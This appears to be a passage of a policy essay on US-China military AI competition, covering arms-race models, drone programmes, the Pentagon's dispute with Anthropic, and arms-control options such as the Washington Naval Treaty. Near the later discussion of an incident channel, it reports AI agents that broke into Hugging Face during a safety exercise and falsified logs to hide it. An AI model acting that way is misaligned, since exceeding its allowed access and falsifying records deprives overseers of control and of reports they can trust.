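One country's reaction to the other is easier to see in a single programme than in a budget. In September 2025 Xi watched a military parade in Beijing with the leaders of Russia and North Korea. The parade included several drone models that could fly autonomously alongside fighter jets. Three American defence and intelligence officials told Frenkel and colleagues that the Pentagon concluded its own programme for such drones was behind China's, and that officials pressed American companies to speed up. In March 2026 the defence company Anduril began making similar-looking drones in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. One official called this part of an effort to close the gap.

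This is good evidence of reaction, because the events happened in the right order and the people involved gave the reason themselves. But it explains fairly little. Anduril beat an existing schedule, so the parade may explain the three months it gained but not the aircraft itself. The autonomous warfare group's work also predates its new budget. The group absorbed Replicator, a Biden-era programme to acquire thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific (Breaking Defense, 2026). Replicator was probably a response to China's growing overall strength in the Pacific rather than to anything in the parade.

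The officials' judgment that the United States was behind also deserves some caution. Frenkel and colleagues write that nobody is sure which country is ahead, and that intelligence officers try to work it out by watching factories, weapons deals and displays like this one. A parade can show that a country has built an aircraft, but not how well the software flies it. American officials overestimated Soviet missile strength in the late 1950s, and in the spring of 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to ask Congress for a large sum for drones.

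If the United States and China both see that AI improves weapons, both will buy it, even if neither pays attention to the other. This parallel modernisation would produce many of the same purchases as the mutual reaction in Richardson's equations, so rising spending alone does not show which is happening. The clearest evidence of reaction would be one country slowing down after the other did, but neither has slowed down yet.

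Hegseth's strategy contains evidence for both explanations. He writes about adversaries and an "AI arms race", but he doesn't name China or any other rival state in the memorandum. He says that the pace of American commercial innovation "fueled" the race. His most specific deadline is for the armed forces to have the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. The deadline therefore depends on when American companies release models, regardless of what China has fielded. Without a serious rival, the Pentagon might set a later deadline, but it would probably still want the new models.

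Any Chinese reaction to American programmes is harder to trace. Chinese engineers must have started work on the drones shown in the September 2025 parade years earlier, and they may have had American projects in mind. Frenkel and colleagues give an American account of the decision-making but no comparable Chinese one.

### The war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has given the United States and China each a reason to buy drones, whatever the other does. Peter Quaranto writes for Notre Dame's Kroc Institute that Ukrainian and Russian forces have reportedly used AI to guide drone swarms over long distances and through air defences. Russia uses the war to test and refine its systems, and American officials say it is building Lancet drones that can circle an area and choose their own targets. Any defence ministry would want similar weapons, and defences against them. The Senate committee complains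 that American forces have been slow to apply the lessons of modern battlefields.

Some of the growth in American and Chinese drone programmes is therefore likely to be a response to the war in Ukraine. This weakens the case for calling the build-up an arms race in Wallace's sense, because an outside event is driving part of the spending. But each country can see the other's new drones and not the reasons for buying them, so drones that Washington buys because of Ukraine may still frighten Beijing.

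Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that smaller wars are likely to speed up competition in military AI, because they show what works and spread it to other countries. They describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already share what they learn. If this is right, China can benefit from Russian experience without fighting, much as the United States can learn from Ukraine. Kempkey and colleagues are confident only about the direction of the effect on competition and do not estimate its size. They also think how faster competition affects the risk of a great-power war depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attackers or defenders.

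The war also shows how a competition can spread to more countries. India, Israel and Iran are investing in military AI, and France, Germany, Britain and Poland are rearming because they doubt Trump's commitment to NATO. Few of these governments are competing for superintelligence or could expect to win a race for it. They want weapons good enough against their neighbours, who are also buying. Frenkel and colleagues call the whole competition a race, but one "without any obvious endpoint", which is close to the definition of a contest for relative power.

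### Whether race talk creates the race

Some critics think that American officials and companies are helping to create the rivalry they describe. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" have almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Some of these actors probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which would gain from lighter regulation and know more about AI than the officials they advise. Rendall and colleagues compare these companies to earlier groups that exaggerated foreign threats and had both privileged information and a narrow interest in tough policies. Rendall and colleagues also fear that China will feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted.

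The trust dilemma shows how this could happen. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a state needs to be only about 11 per cent sure of its rival's restraint to hold back itself, but about 93 per cent sure if it would lose its independence by holding back alone. Hearing Americans say "We are racing" could lower a Chinese leader's estimate of the chance that the United States will hold back. Hearing "Whoever wins AI, wins" could make holding back alone seem more dangerous. A leader who thought there was an even chance of American restraint would hold back before hearing the second slogan and press on after believing it, although neither the technology nor American plans had changed.

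The companies fit this account less neatly than they once did. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was still urging actions that would "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". But in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies slow the growth of AI capabilities, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him. By then the White House was promoting the race against the wishes of these two companies, which were among the best placed to win it. Yeni Şafak reports that Vice President JD Vance thought the many companies asking for regulation seemed "a bit of a Trojan horse".

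The claim that talk causes the race is also hard to reconcile with the claim that China is not racing. The White House declared a race in July 2025, and American defence officials had used similar language since at least 2018. If such talk were enough to start a race to superintelligence, China should be showing clearer signs of one by now. Rendall and colleagues could fairly answer that such effects take time, or that Chinese leaders pay more attention to what the United States does, including its chip sales. If the second answer is right, the talk would be less dangerous than Rendall and colleagues fear.

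The self-fulfilling account is more convincing for military AI in general, where fear of the other side's drones has already changed at least one production schedule. Even there, the change was a response to hardware on display, not to a speech. China's plan to lead in AI dates from 2017, and China would have had reasons to modernise its forces even if no American had ever mentioned a race. It would count strongly against the self-fulfilling account if internal Chinese documents justified the main programmes without reference to American intentions, or if Washington dropped the language of winning and Chinese investment continued at the same pace. If Chinese investment slowed instead, while American programmes stayed the same, the critics' case would be much stronger.

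## Holding back alone: testing, speed and human control

A state can hold back on its own by testing a weapon fully before fielding it, or by keeping people in charge of decisions that a machine could make faster. How much a state loses by delaying a weapon depends on whether it is in a race to a goal or a contest for relative power, but it faces pressure to let machines decide in both.

### What a delay costs

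In a race to a goal, a delay matters only if it changes who finishes first. Suppose two equal rivals each expect to reach the goal in about ten years, give or take two years. If one stops for three months to test its systems, its chance of finishing first falls from 50 to about 46 per cent. If both expect to finish in about a year, give or take two months, the same stop lowers its chance to about 14 per cent. These figures treat the two finishing dates as independent and normally distributed. With the goal this close, a state with a six-month lead would still have an 86 per cent chance of finishing first after the same stop, down from 98 per cent. A government therefore has most reason to skip tests when it thinks its rival is level and the goal is near.

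In a contest for relative power, a state that delays fielding a weapon loses part of its share of power for a while. Suppose two states each have a strength of 100, and both have developed an AI weapon that will add 20 if it works. If one fields the weapon now and the other spends a year testing, then under the ratio formula with a decisiveness of 1, the second state's share falls from 50 to about 45 per cent for that year and recovers once it fields its own. The loss is permanent only if the rival makes a lasting gain in the meantime, such as seizing territory.

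Fielding a weapon that fails could weaken a state more than waiting would. Suppose a failure, such as drones attacking their own side, would cut the state's strength by 20. If the rival's weapon works, fielding an untested one is better that year only if its chance of failure is below about 45 per cent. If a failure would cut strength by 50, the threshold is about 22 per cent. Both thresholds would be lower if the damage took more than a year to repair. A state therefore has a good self-interested reason to test weapons that could fail disastrously, but it might still rationally field one with a fairly high chance of a minor failure.

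### Fielding weapons before testing them

The V-22 Osprey is an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Scharre recounts in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that it crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. One known hazard was vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own downwash and loses lift. Government investigators found that "schedule pressures" had led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of this hazard. In April 2000, vortex ring state caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had been more important than doing all the testing they could.

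That deadline came from the budget, not a foreign rival, so the V-22 is good evidence that armed forces cut tests under pressure, but not that competition between states makes them do it. A slow bureaucracy doesn't prevent shortcuts either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from first idea to deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

Hegseth's Department of War memorandum, in which he called slowness riskier than "imperfect alignment", adds pressure from foreign competition. He lists testing and certification among the areas where the Pentagon must remove "blockers", and tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He also set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law.

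Hegseth's 30-day deadline for adopting new commercial AI models leaves little time to find their faults. But he also ordered officials to measure how much AI systems help on missions. *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, a commentary in Inkstick, therefore goes too far when it concludes that the Pentagon now measures success by how fast it adopts technology, not by reliability or performance.

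The memorandum shows what Hegseth ordered, but not how many tests programmes then carried out. A lawsuit brought by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, provides some evidence of what happened in practice. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers tested each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. The finding rested on Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut. The testers gave Claude realistic prompts and compared its responses with people's responses and other baselines. The Pentagon had therefore not stopped testing Anthropic's models, though prompts alone cannot show how a model would perform in combat.

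Testing was already weak before Hegseth took office. Scharre cites a 2019 RAND assessment that found the Pentagon's methods "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI systems were safe and worked well. Because the methods themselves are immature, some of the danger would remain even if programmes completed every planned test.

Armed forces have their own reasons to test weapons, because a weapon that fails can lose a battle or kill its users. Scharre notes that military equipment is often made tougher than commercial products, even if this makes it heavier or harder to use. American submarines have very few accidents because the navy follows strict procedures. But armed forces accept accidents as part of their work. From 2006 to 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. In peacetime, commanders also learn little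 about how a weapon would perform against a real enemy. Self-interest is therefore a better safeguard for equipment that soldiers use every day than for AI weapons whose faults might appear only in a war.

### Race claims against regulation

American politicians and companies also cite the need for speed to argue against civilian regulation. Soon after taking office in 2025, Trump rescinded an order by President Biden that required AI companies to report basic safety information. Arbel and Tokson quote Senator Ted Cruz, who said that year that the United States would beat China through innovation, not "European style regulations". Vance worried that if the United States paused AI development to work on safety, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." A technology trade group cited the race to argue for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Congress considered but did not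 enact.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) identifies three assumptions behind such claims: that the lead gained by moving faster will last, that regulation slows companies down a lot, and that faster development without safeguards makes the country safer. He rejects all three. He argues that a lead won't last because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. His case that good regulation can help innovation is weaker, because much of the research on this concerns environmental rules, which may affect companies differently from AI rules.

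Even in a close race, a rule affects the outcome only if it delays work toward the goal. Requiring companies to report tests they already carry out would take very little time, while holding back every new model for six months could make the country lose the race. In a contest for relative power, even the six-month rule would make the country lose only a share of power that it could later recover. Cruz argues in general terms and does not distinguish between these cases.

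Civilian regulation also affects military safety. If companies do fewer checks before releasing a model, more of its faults will reach the armed forces that use it.

### Why speed needs no finish line

Testing delays a weapon once, before it enters service, so a state that is a year ahead can use some of that year for tests. Human approval adds a delay in every engagement, and the state cannot use its lead in the same way to give an operator a few more seconds to decide whether to fire.

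In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, imagined rivals with fully automated weapons while American machines only helped people to decide. If the automated weapons made faster decisions, he asked, "even if they're bad, how would we respond?"

Suppose two forces require a person to approve every shot, and each wins half of their encounters. If one removes this step and begins to win 70 per cent, the other has a strong reason to do the same. Once both have done so, each is back to winning half, but no person approves the shots. The two forces would face this pressure even if neither could ever win the wider competition, because the advantage depends only on which of them is faster. Better testing would not remove the pressure either, because a reliable automated weapon gives the enemy even more reason to automate.

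Scharre compares this to financial markets, where programs that trade in milliseconds have contributed to "flash crashes", in which prices suddenly plunge or jump. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which automatically stop trading when prices move too fast. No regulator can stop a battle, so states would have to agree on limits themselves. The comparison is imperfect because trading programs interact all day, while rival armed forces seldom fight. Military systems therefore have fewer chances to set each other off, but this also makes it harder for their makers to discover that they might.

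Armed forces already let machines respond without human approval in a few areas, such as defending ships, bases and vehicles against incoming rockets and missiles. Scharre is more worried about automating wider operations. Forces that acted faster than their leaders could decide might escalate a war that nobody intended, or keep fighting after the leaders wanted to stop.

The war in Ukraine provides some evidence that competition is already leading militaries to delegate decisions to AI. Arbel and Tokson write that both sides use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission, and they see this as a preview of how competition leads people to delegate too much. But some of these drones are autonomous because jamming cuts the link to the pilot. The commander must then choose between an autonomous attack and no attack, however fast the enemy acts. The drones'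 ability to attack without permission also does not show how often they do so.

People can lose control in practice even if they still approve every target. American planners used Maven to select 1,000 Iranian targets in a day, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many planners could have worked at once, so we can't tell from this average how long anyone spent on a single target. But it gives a rough idea of how fast a rival would have to plan to keep up, and careful checks would make that harder.

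### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic tried to limit how the Pentagon could use its AI, Claude. According to Lin's judgment, American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means to enforce them.

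The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began in autumn 2025, when they were discussing whether to put Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and the company believed that existing law was not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind.

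On 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but gave it three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, a designation for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any business with the company. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March.

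The Pentagon said it objected to a supplier inserting itself "into the chain of command", according to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, also made an argument about speed. MeriTalk's *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From Using Anthropic’s AI* quotes him as saying that the Pentagon should not have to call Amodei for permission to shoot down a drone swarm. He later told the court that Anthropic had proposed such calls for exceptions to its limits. A phone call would take too long during an attack. That is a good argument against case-by-case permission, but not against every limit, because a contract could permit defence against drones in advance.

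The Pentagon also argued that the law already prohibited the uses Anthropic feared, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. This suggests the two sides disagreed mainly about who should set the limits, so the dispute is weak evidence that the Pentagon was about to let Claude make lethal decisions.

On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave the armed forces and their contractors 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products in military work. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the measures against the company but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers lawfully. Davies sent a second memorandum on 2 April. It was almost identical but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk" and moved the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors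 to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). She may have wanted the removal to look like an ordinary change of supplier.

The order then spread through the defence industry. In April the defence company General Atomics passed it on to its suppliers in its *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026). On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report any use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Complying was difficult because software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor might not know which of its programs used Claude. Trump had meanwhile issued a memorandum that made the Pentagon's position general policy. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that, with few exceptions, the memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI.

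On 27 August Lin ruled that the designation and the wider bans were unlawful. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that Anthropic had no way to alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon was using it. The government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to reflect the company's moral views. Lin was not persuaded, partly because Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to an agreement. But she confirmed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

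Despite her ruling, Michael said on 3 September that Anthropic was still a designated risk for the Pentagon and the defence industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). On 25 September, in a separate case, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

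The Pentagon has since said it no longer uses Anthropic's products. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain*, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and defence contract work. Lin's ruling against the broader federal restrictions remains in force, and Anthropic can still ask the full appeals court or the Supreme Court to hear its case.

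Anthropic had some bargaining power at first, because in March 2026 its models were the only ones from an AI company on the Pentagon's classified systems, and American forces were using Claude in the war on Iran. But Hegseth told the company that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon after the talks with Anthropic broke down. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in total revenue in 2026. One company's refusal can delay a military use of AI and draw public attention to it, but it is unlikely to prevent that use if a competitor will supply a similar model.

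### Pauses by AI companies

AI companies have also paused some of their own training. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes pausing part of its training for two weeks that summer. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses are evidence that a leading company can briefly pause some of its training without waiting for its competitors to do the same.

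The two companies' pauses are much weaker evidence about whether Washington or Beijing would hold back without proof that the other had done so. Both companies paused only some of their work. A company that falls behind risks losing customers, while a government may fear losing a war. The companies also did not have to withdraw weapons or trust a foreign rival to do the same.

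## Arms control: what rivals can agree to limit

A government that will not limit its weapons alone may agree to limit them if its rival does the same. The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin set out the theory of such bargains in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They took arms control to mean "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that make war less likely, limit the damage if it comes, or reduce the cost of preparing for it. Rivals can cooperate in this way without trusting each other or settling their quarrel, as long as they share some interest, such as avoiding a war that neither wants.

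Schelling and Halperin counted informal understandings as arms control, along with restraint that one side shows in the hope that the other will reciprocate. They did not equate arms control with having fewer weapons, and thought that adding weapons could sometimes help. For example, missiles that can survive a surprise attack give leaders less reason to fire in haste.

### What each model would limit

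If rivals agree to slow a race to a goal, the prize for finishing first remains. Suppose one state is 30 months from the goal and its rival is 36 months away. If both agree to work at half speed, they need 60 and 72 months, and the first state still wins. Both could use the extra time for testing or further negotiation. But if the rival secretly returned to full speed, it would arrive after 36 months, two years before the state that kept its word.

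An agreement in a race has to stop both sides short of the goal. They would have to agree where the goal lies, although nobody knows how capable an AI system must be to bring a decisive advantage, and set the limit well below that point, since a state that cheated would start from the limit rather than from zero. If the limit is above what either side has now, the state that is behind can catch up while the leader waits. The leader will accept this only if it thinks winning would be dangerous even for the winner, as in a trust dilemma. Holding the two sides to a fixed ratio would be useless, because a state allowed to reach the goal would win the race even if its rival were allowed to get three-fifths of the way there.

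In a contest for relative power, both states can cut their forces and keep their relative standing. Suppose their strengths are 60 and 40. Under the ratio formula with a decisiveness of 1, the stronger state has 60 per cent of the prize, and it keeps that share if both halve their forces. If each gives up 20 units instead, the stronger state's share rises to 67 per cent.

The difference formula reverses this result. Only the gap between the two forces matters, here 20 units, so the shares stay the same if each state gives up 20 units. Halving both forces shrinks the gap to 10, and with a decisiveness of 0.04 the stronger state's share falls from 69 to 60 per cent. Two governments that want to preserve the balance can therefore disagree about which cuts would do so, even if both negotiate in good faith.

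States in a contest can also ban a particular weapon or use, or agree on rules of conduct. A ban is attractive if the weapon would make war worse for both sides without helping either. Such limits would not stop a race to superintelligence, because a state that requires a person to approve every attack can still build it. Some are worth having even in a race, because a government has little to gain from letting software launch its nuclear weapons without human approval.

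### The Washington Naval Treaty

The best-known agreement based on ratios is the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922. The United States, Britain and Japan had begun expensive battleship programmes. With France and Italy, they agreed to cap the total tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers.

| | Capital ships, tons | Share of the American limit | Aircraft carriers, tons |
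|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |

The three largest navies scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships. With a few exceptions, the five powers also agreed to start no new capital ships for ten years. The United States did not begin another battleship until 1937.

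The hardest bargaining was over Japan's ratio. Japanese naval planners wanted 70 per cent of American tonnage because they reckoned that a fleet crossing the Pacific would need to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender. At 70 per cent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's, just below that threshold, and at 60 per cent it would be 1.67 times, above it. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, so the Americans knew they could hold out for 60. In return for Japan's acceptance, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their western Pacific territories, including the Philippines and Hong Kong. The deal had to cover bases as well as ships because the effect of a given ratio depended on where the fleets would fight.

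Competition then moved to ships that the treaty only partly limited. The five powers had limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but had not limited the number of cruisers, and all five were soon building them at or near the maximum size. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed because Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones. In London in 1930, the three largest naval powers agreed on limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. They exempted surface ships of up to 600 tons, so Japan designed torpedo boats to fit within that limit and loaded them with the guns of a much larger ship. One of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in rough seas in 1934, and about 100 of its crew died.

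The Washington treaty's limits saved the participants a great deal of money on battleships and kept their relative standing in that class roughly fixed for almost 15 years. The contest model predicts this for states that accept the existing balance. The limits could not hold once Japan wanted a larger share. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later.

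Governments could expect the same kind of shift with AI. If they capped the number of armed drones, each side would put more effort into its drones' software. If they capped the computing power used to train a model, companies would look for more efficient algorithms. Limits on AI would also be harder to check than limits on battleships, which took years to build in shipyards that foreigners could often watch. Even so, when Japan began building the battleship *Yamato* in 1937, it hid the work behind screens, and American intelligence badly underestimated the ship.

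### Why agreements are rare

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that rivals seldom agree to arm less, even though both would save money, because the transparency needed to verify compliance can also expose a state to attack. If every form of inspection is either too weak to reassure one side or too revealing for the other, they will keep arming.

Suppose an agreement would save a state 20 units of value, and a successful surprise attack would destroy 200. If thorough inspections would reveal enough to raise the chance of such an attack by more than 10 percentage points, the state is better off without the agreement. Lighter inspections might add only 2 points, but the rival may then refuse to sign because it could not detect a secret programme. An agreement is possible only if some method of inspection can detect cheating while revealing little else.

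Coe and Vaynman test the argument on Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War, rivalries that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq had destroyed most of its forbidden weapons but obstructed the UN inspectors who could have confirmed it. Saddam Hussein had some reason to fear the inspectors, because American intelligence officers used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services, and in December 1998 American and British forces bombed some of those services' buildings. The Cold War superpowers first agreed to limit missile launchers in 1972, after satellites made it possible to count silos without sending inspectors.

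Coe and Vaynman's trade-off does not explain every arms control failure. Japan left the naval treaties because it wanted more ships than they allowed, and better inspection would not have kept it in. The trade-off matters most when two states would both keep an agreement if each could verify the other's compliance.

### Chips and models with two uses

AI makes this trade-off harder. Inspectors can count missiles without learning how to build them, but if they examine an AI model closely enough to know what it can do, they may also learn how to copy or fool it. A country that knew how its rival's targeting software recognises tanks could disguise its own accordingly.

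Civilian and military work also use the same equipment. One data centre can run software for a bank's customer service and for planning air strikes, so an inspector trying to rule out the military use might have to look at the bank's data too. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, find that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and both the economy and the armed forces depend on it. AI seems to meet both conditions.

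Inspections could reveal a state's methods to its rival, and how much the state would lose depends on the kind of competition it is in. In a race to a goal, those methods may be all that keeps the leader ahead. In a contest for relative power, the leader would lose part of an advantage that rivals would probably erode anyway by copying its work and hiring its people.

Rivals could agree to limit only what outsiders can see. The largest data centres fill huge buildings and use as much electricity as a city, so governments could cap them without inspecting the models inside. A cap would suit an agreement to stop short of superintelligence, if superintelligence needs data centres of that size. It would not limit targeting programs that run on a drone's own processor, and it would also restrict civilian AI.

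Some bans have also worked without inspections. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently. They had no way to check compliance, yet no army has fielded such lasers on a large scale. But the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also lacked inspections, and the Soviet Union then ran an enormous secret programme. Blinding lasers offered armies little that other weapons did not. An unverified ban on AI weapons is likely to hold only where cheating would bring a similarly small advantage, which excludes most uses that armed forces care about.

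A better answer to Coe and Vaynman is that nuclear powers can safely be more open than Iraq could. The United States and Russia let each other's inspectors visit missile and bomber bases from 2011 to 2020, because each also had submarines that would survive even if the other knew where every silo was. The United States and China could accept some exposure of their AI for the same reason. This answer is weakest if AI could threaten nuclear forces, which is the case that most worries people who see the competition as a race to a goal.

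### What Washington and Beijing agreed before Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting, which focused on military uses, a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the summits of autumn 2026, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of American administration.

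The Lima statement limits how AI is used, but it leaves both countries free to use AI in early warning, intelligence and planning, where a mistake could still mislead the person who decides. It is valuable because it rules out the most dangerous kind of delegation while requiring both sides to give up almost nothing. Because they gave up so little, the statement provides little evidence of whether they would accept a more demanding limit.

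Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue between their governments (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, the two sides added some details. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council used nearly the same words but wrote "AI" instead of "SI" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue's title does not mean that the two countries are negotiating over superintelligence.

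The channel will need rules before it can work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then need a threshold for notifying each other. A likely trigger for notification would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. A similar break-in happened in July 2026, when almost 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. If agents like these shut down a Chinese hospital, Beijing might mistake the accident for an American attack.

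A message through the channel could help, but only if Beijing believed it. A government that had ordered such an attack would also call it an accident. Regular reports of smaller incidents, including embarrassing ones, would make a later message more credible.

Xi and Trump described their September talks differently. In Xinhua's official text, carried by Yicai's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi said the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and Trump called for more cooperation on AI. Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he added, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

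Researchers have suggested more specific next steps. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents an American and a Chinese view of what the two countries could do about acceptable uses of AI in national security. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that the channel should be used to distinguish accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and that news of any incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

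A scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue*, considers a sweeping framework unrealistic. She proposes exchanges on how to test AI for safety, joint or parallel exercises, talks on terminology, and ways to communicate about incidents. The talks on terminology matter because the two governments cannot limit "autonomous weapons" until they agree on what the phrase means. None of these proposals would reduce either side's forces, which probably makes them easier to adopt.

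In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### What the two governments said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. American officials said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. The Chinese account is vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. That statement does not mention armed forces. The Chinese readout also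 included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

The account of the military part comes from Bessent, who described the agreement to CNBC in several ways the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

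These versions would have very different effects. If the rule required a person to take part in every military decision, neither country could use drones that choose their own targets, or ship defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles. If it covered only the launch of a major operation, both could keep all of these weapons, because a commander would still order the operation. A person who approved a list of 1,000 targets in a day would also satisfy it. This narrower version would probably not require either country to change how its forces work today.

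Trump did not make the agreement any clearer. He told NBC that he and Xi thought some minimum limits were a good thing, but when asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions (Zhang, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). On 20 November he announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", but he gave no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them (KJZZ, 2026, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*). By 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

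The safest reading is that both leaders endorsed human control in principle, and that American officials gave it a military meaning that China had not confirmed in the same words. China may well agree with Bessent's version, since it accepted a similar rule for nuclear weapons in 2024. But the two countries would have no shared text to consult if they disputed a particular weapon.

### The multilateral talks

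Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on inhumane conventional weapons. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. In 2019 they endorsed 11 non-binding guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for the use of weapons. They later told their expert group to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in 2026.

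Most countries want to go further in limiting autonomous weapons than the major military powers do. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly backed further work on these weapons by 156 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia opposed. China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them as lethal systems that nobody can switch off and that evolve by themselves. A ban on that definition would cover almost no weapons that any army wants.

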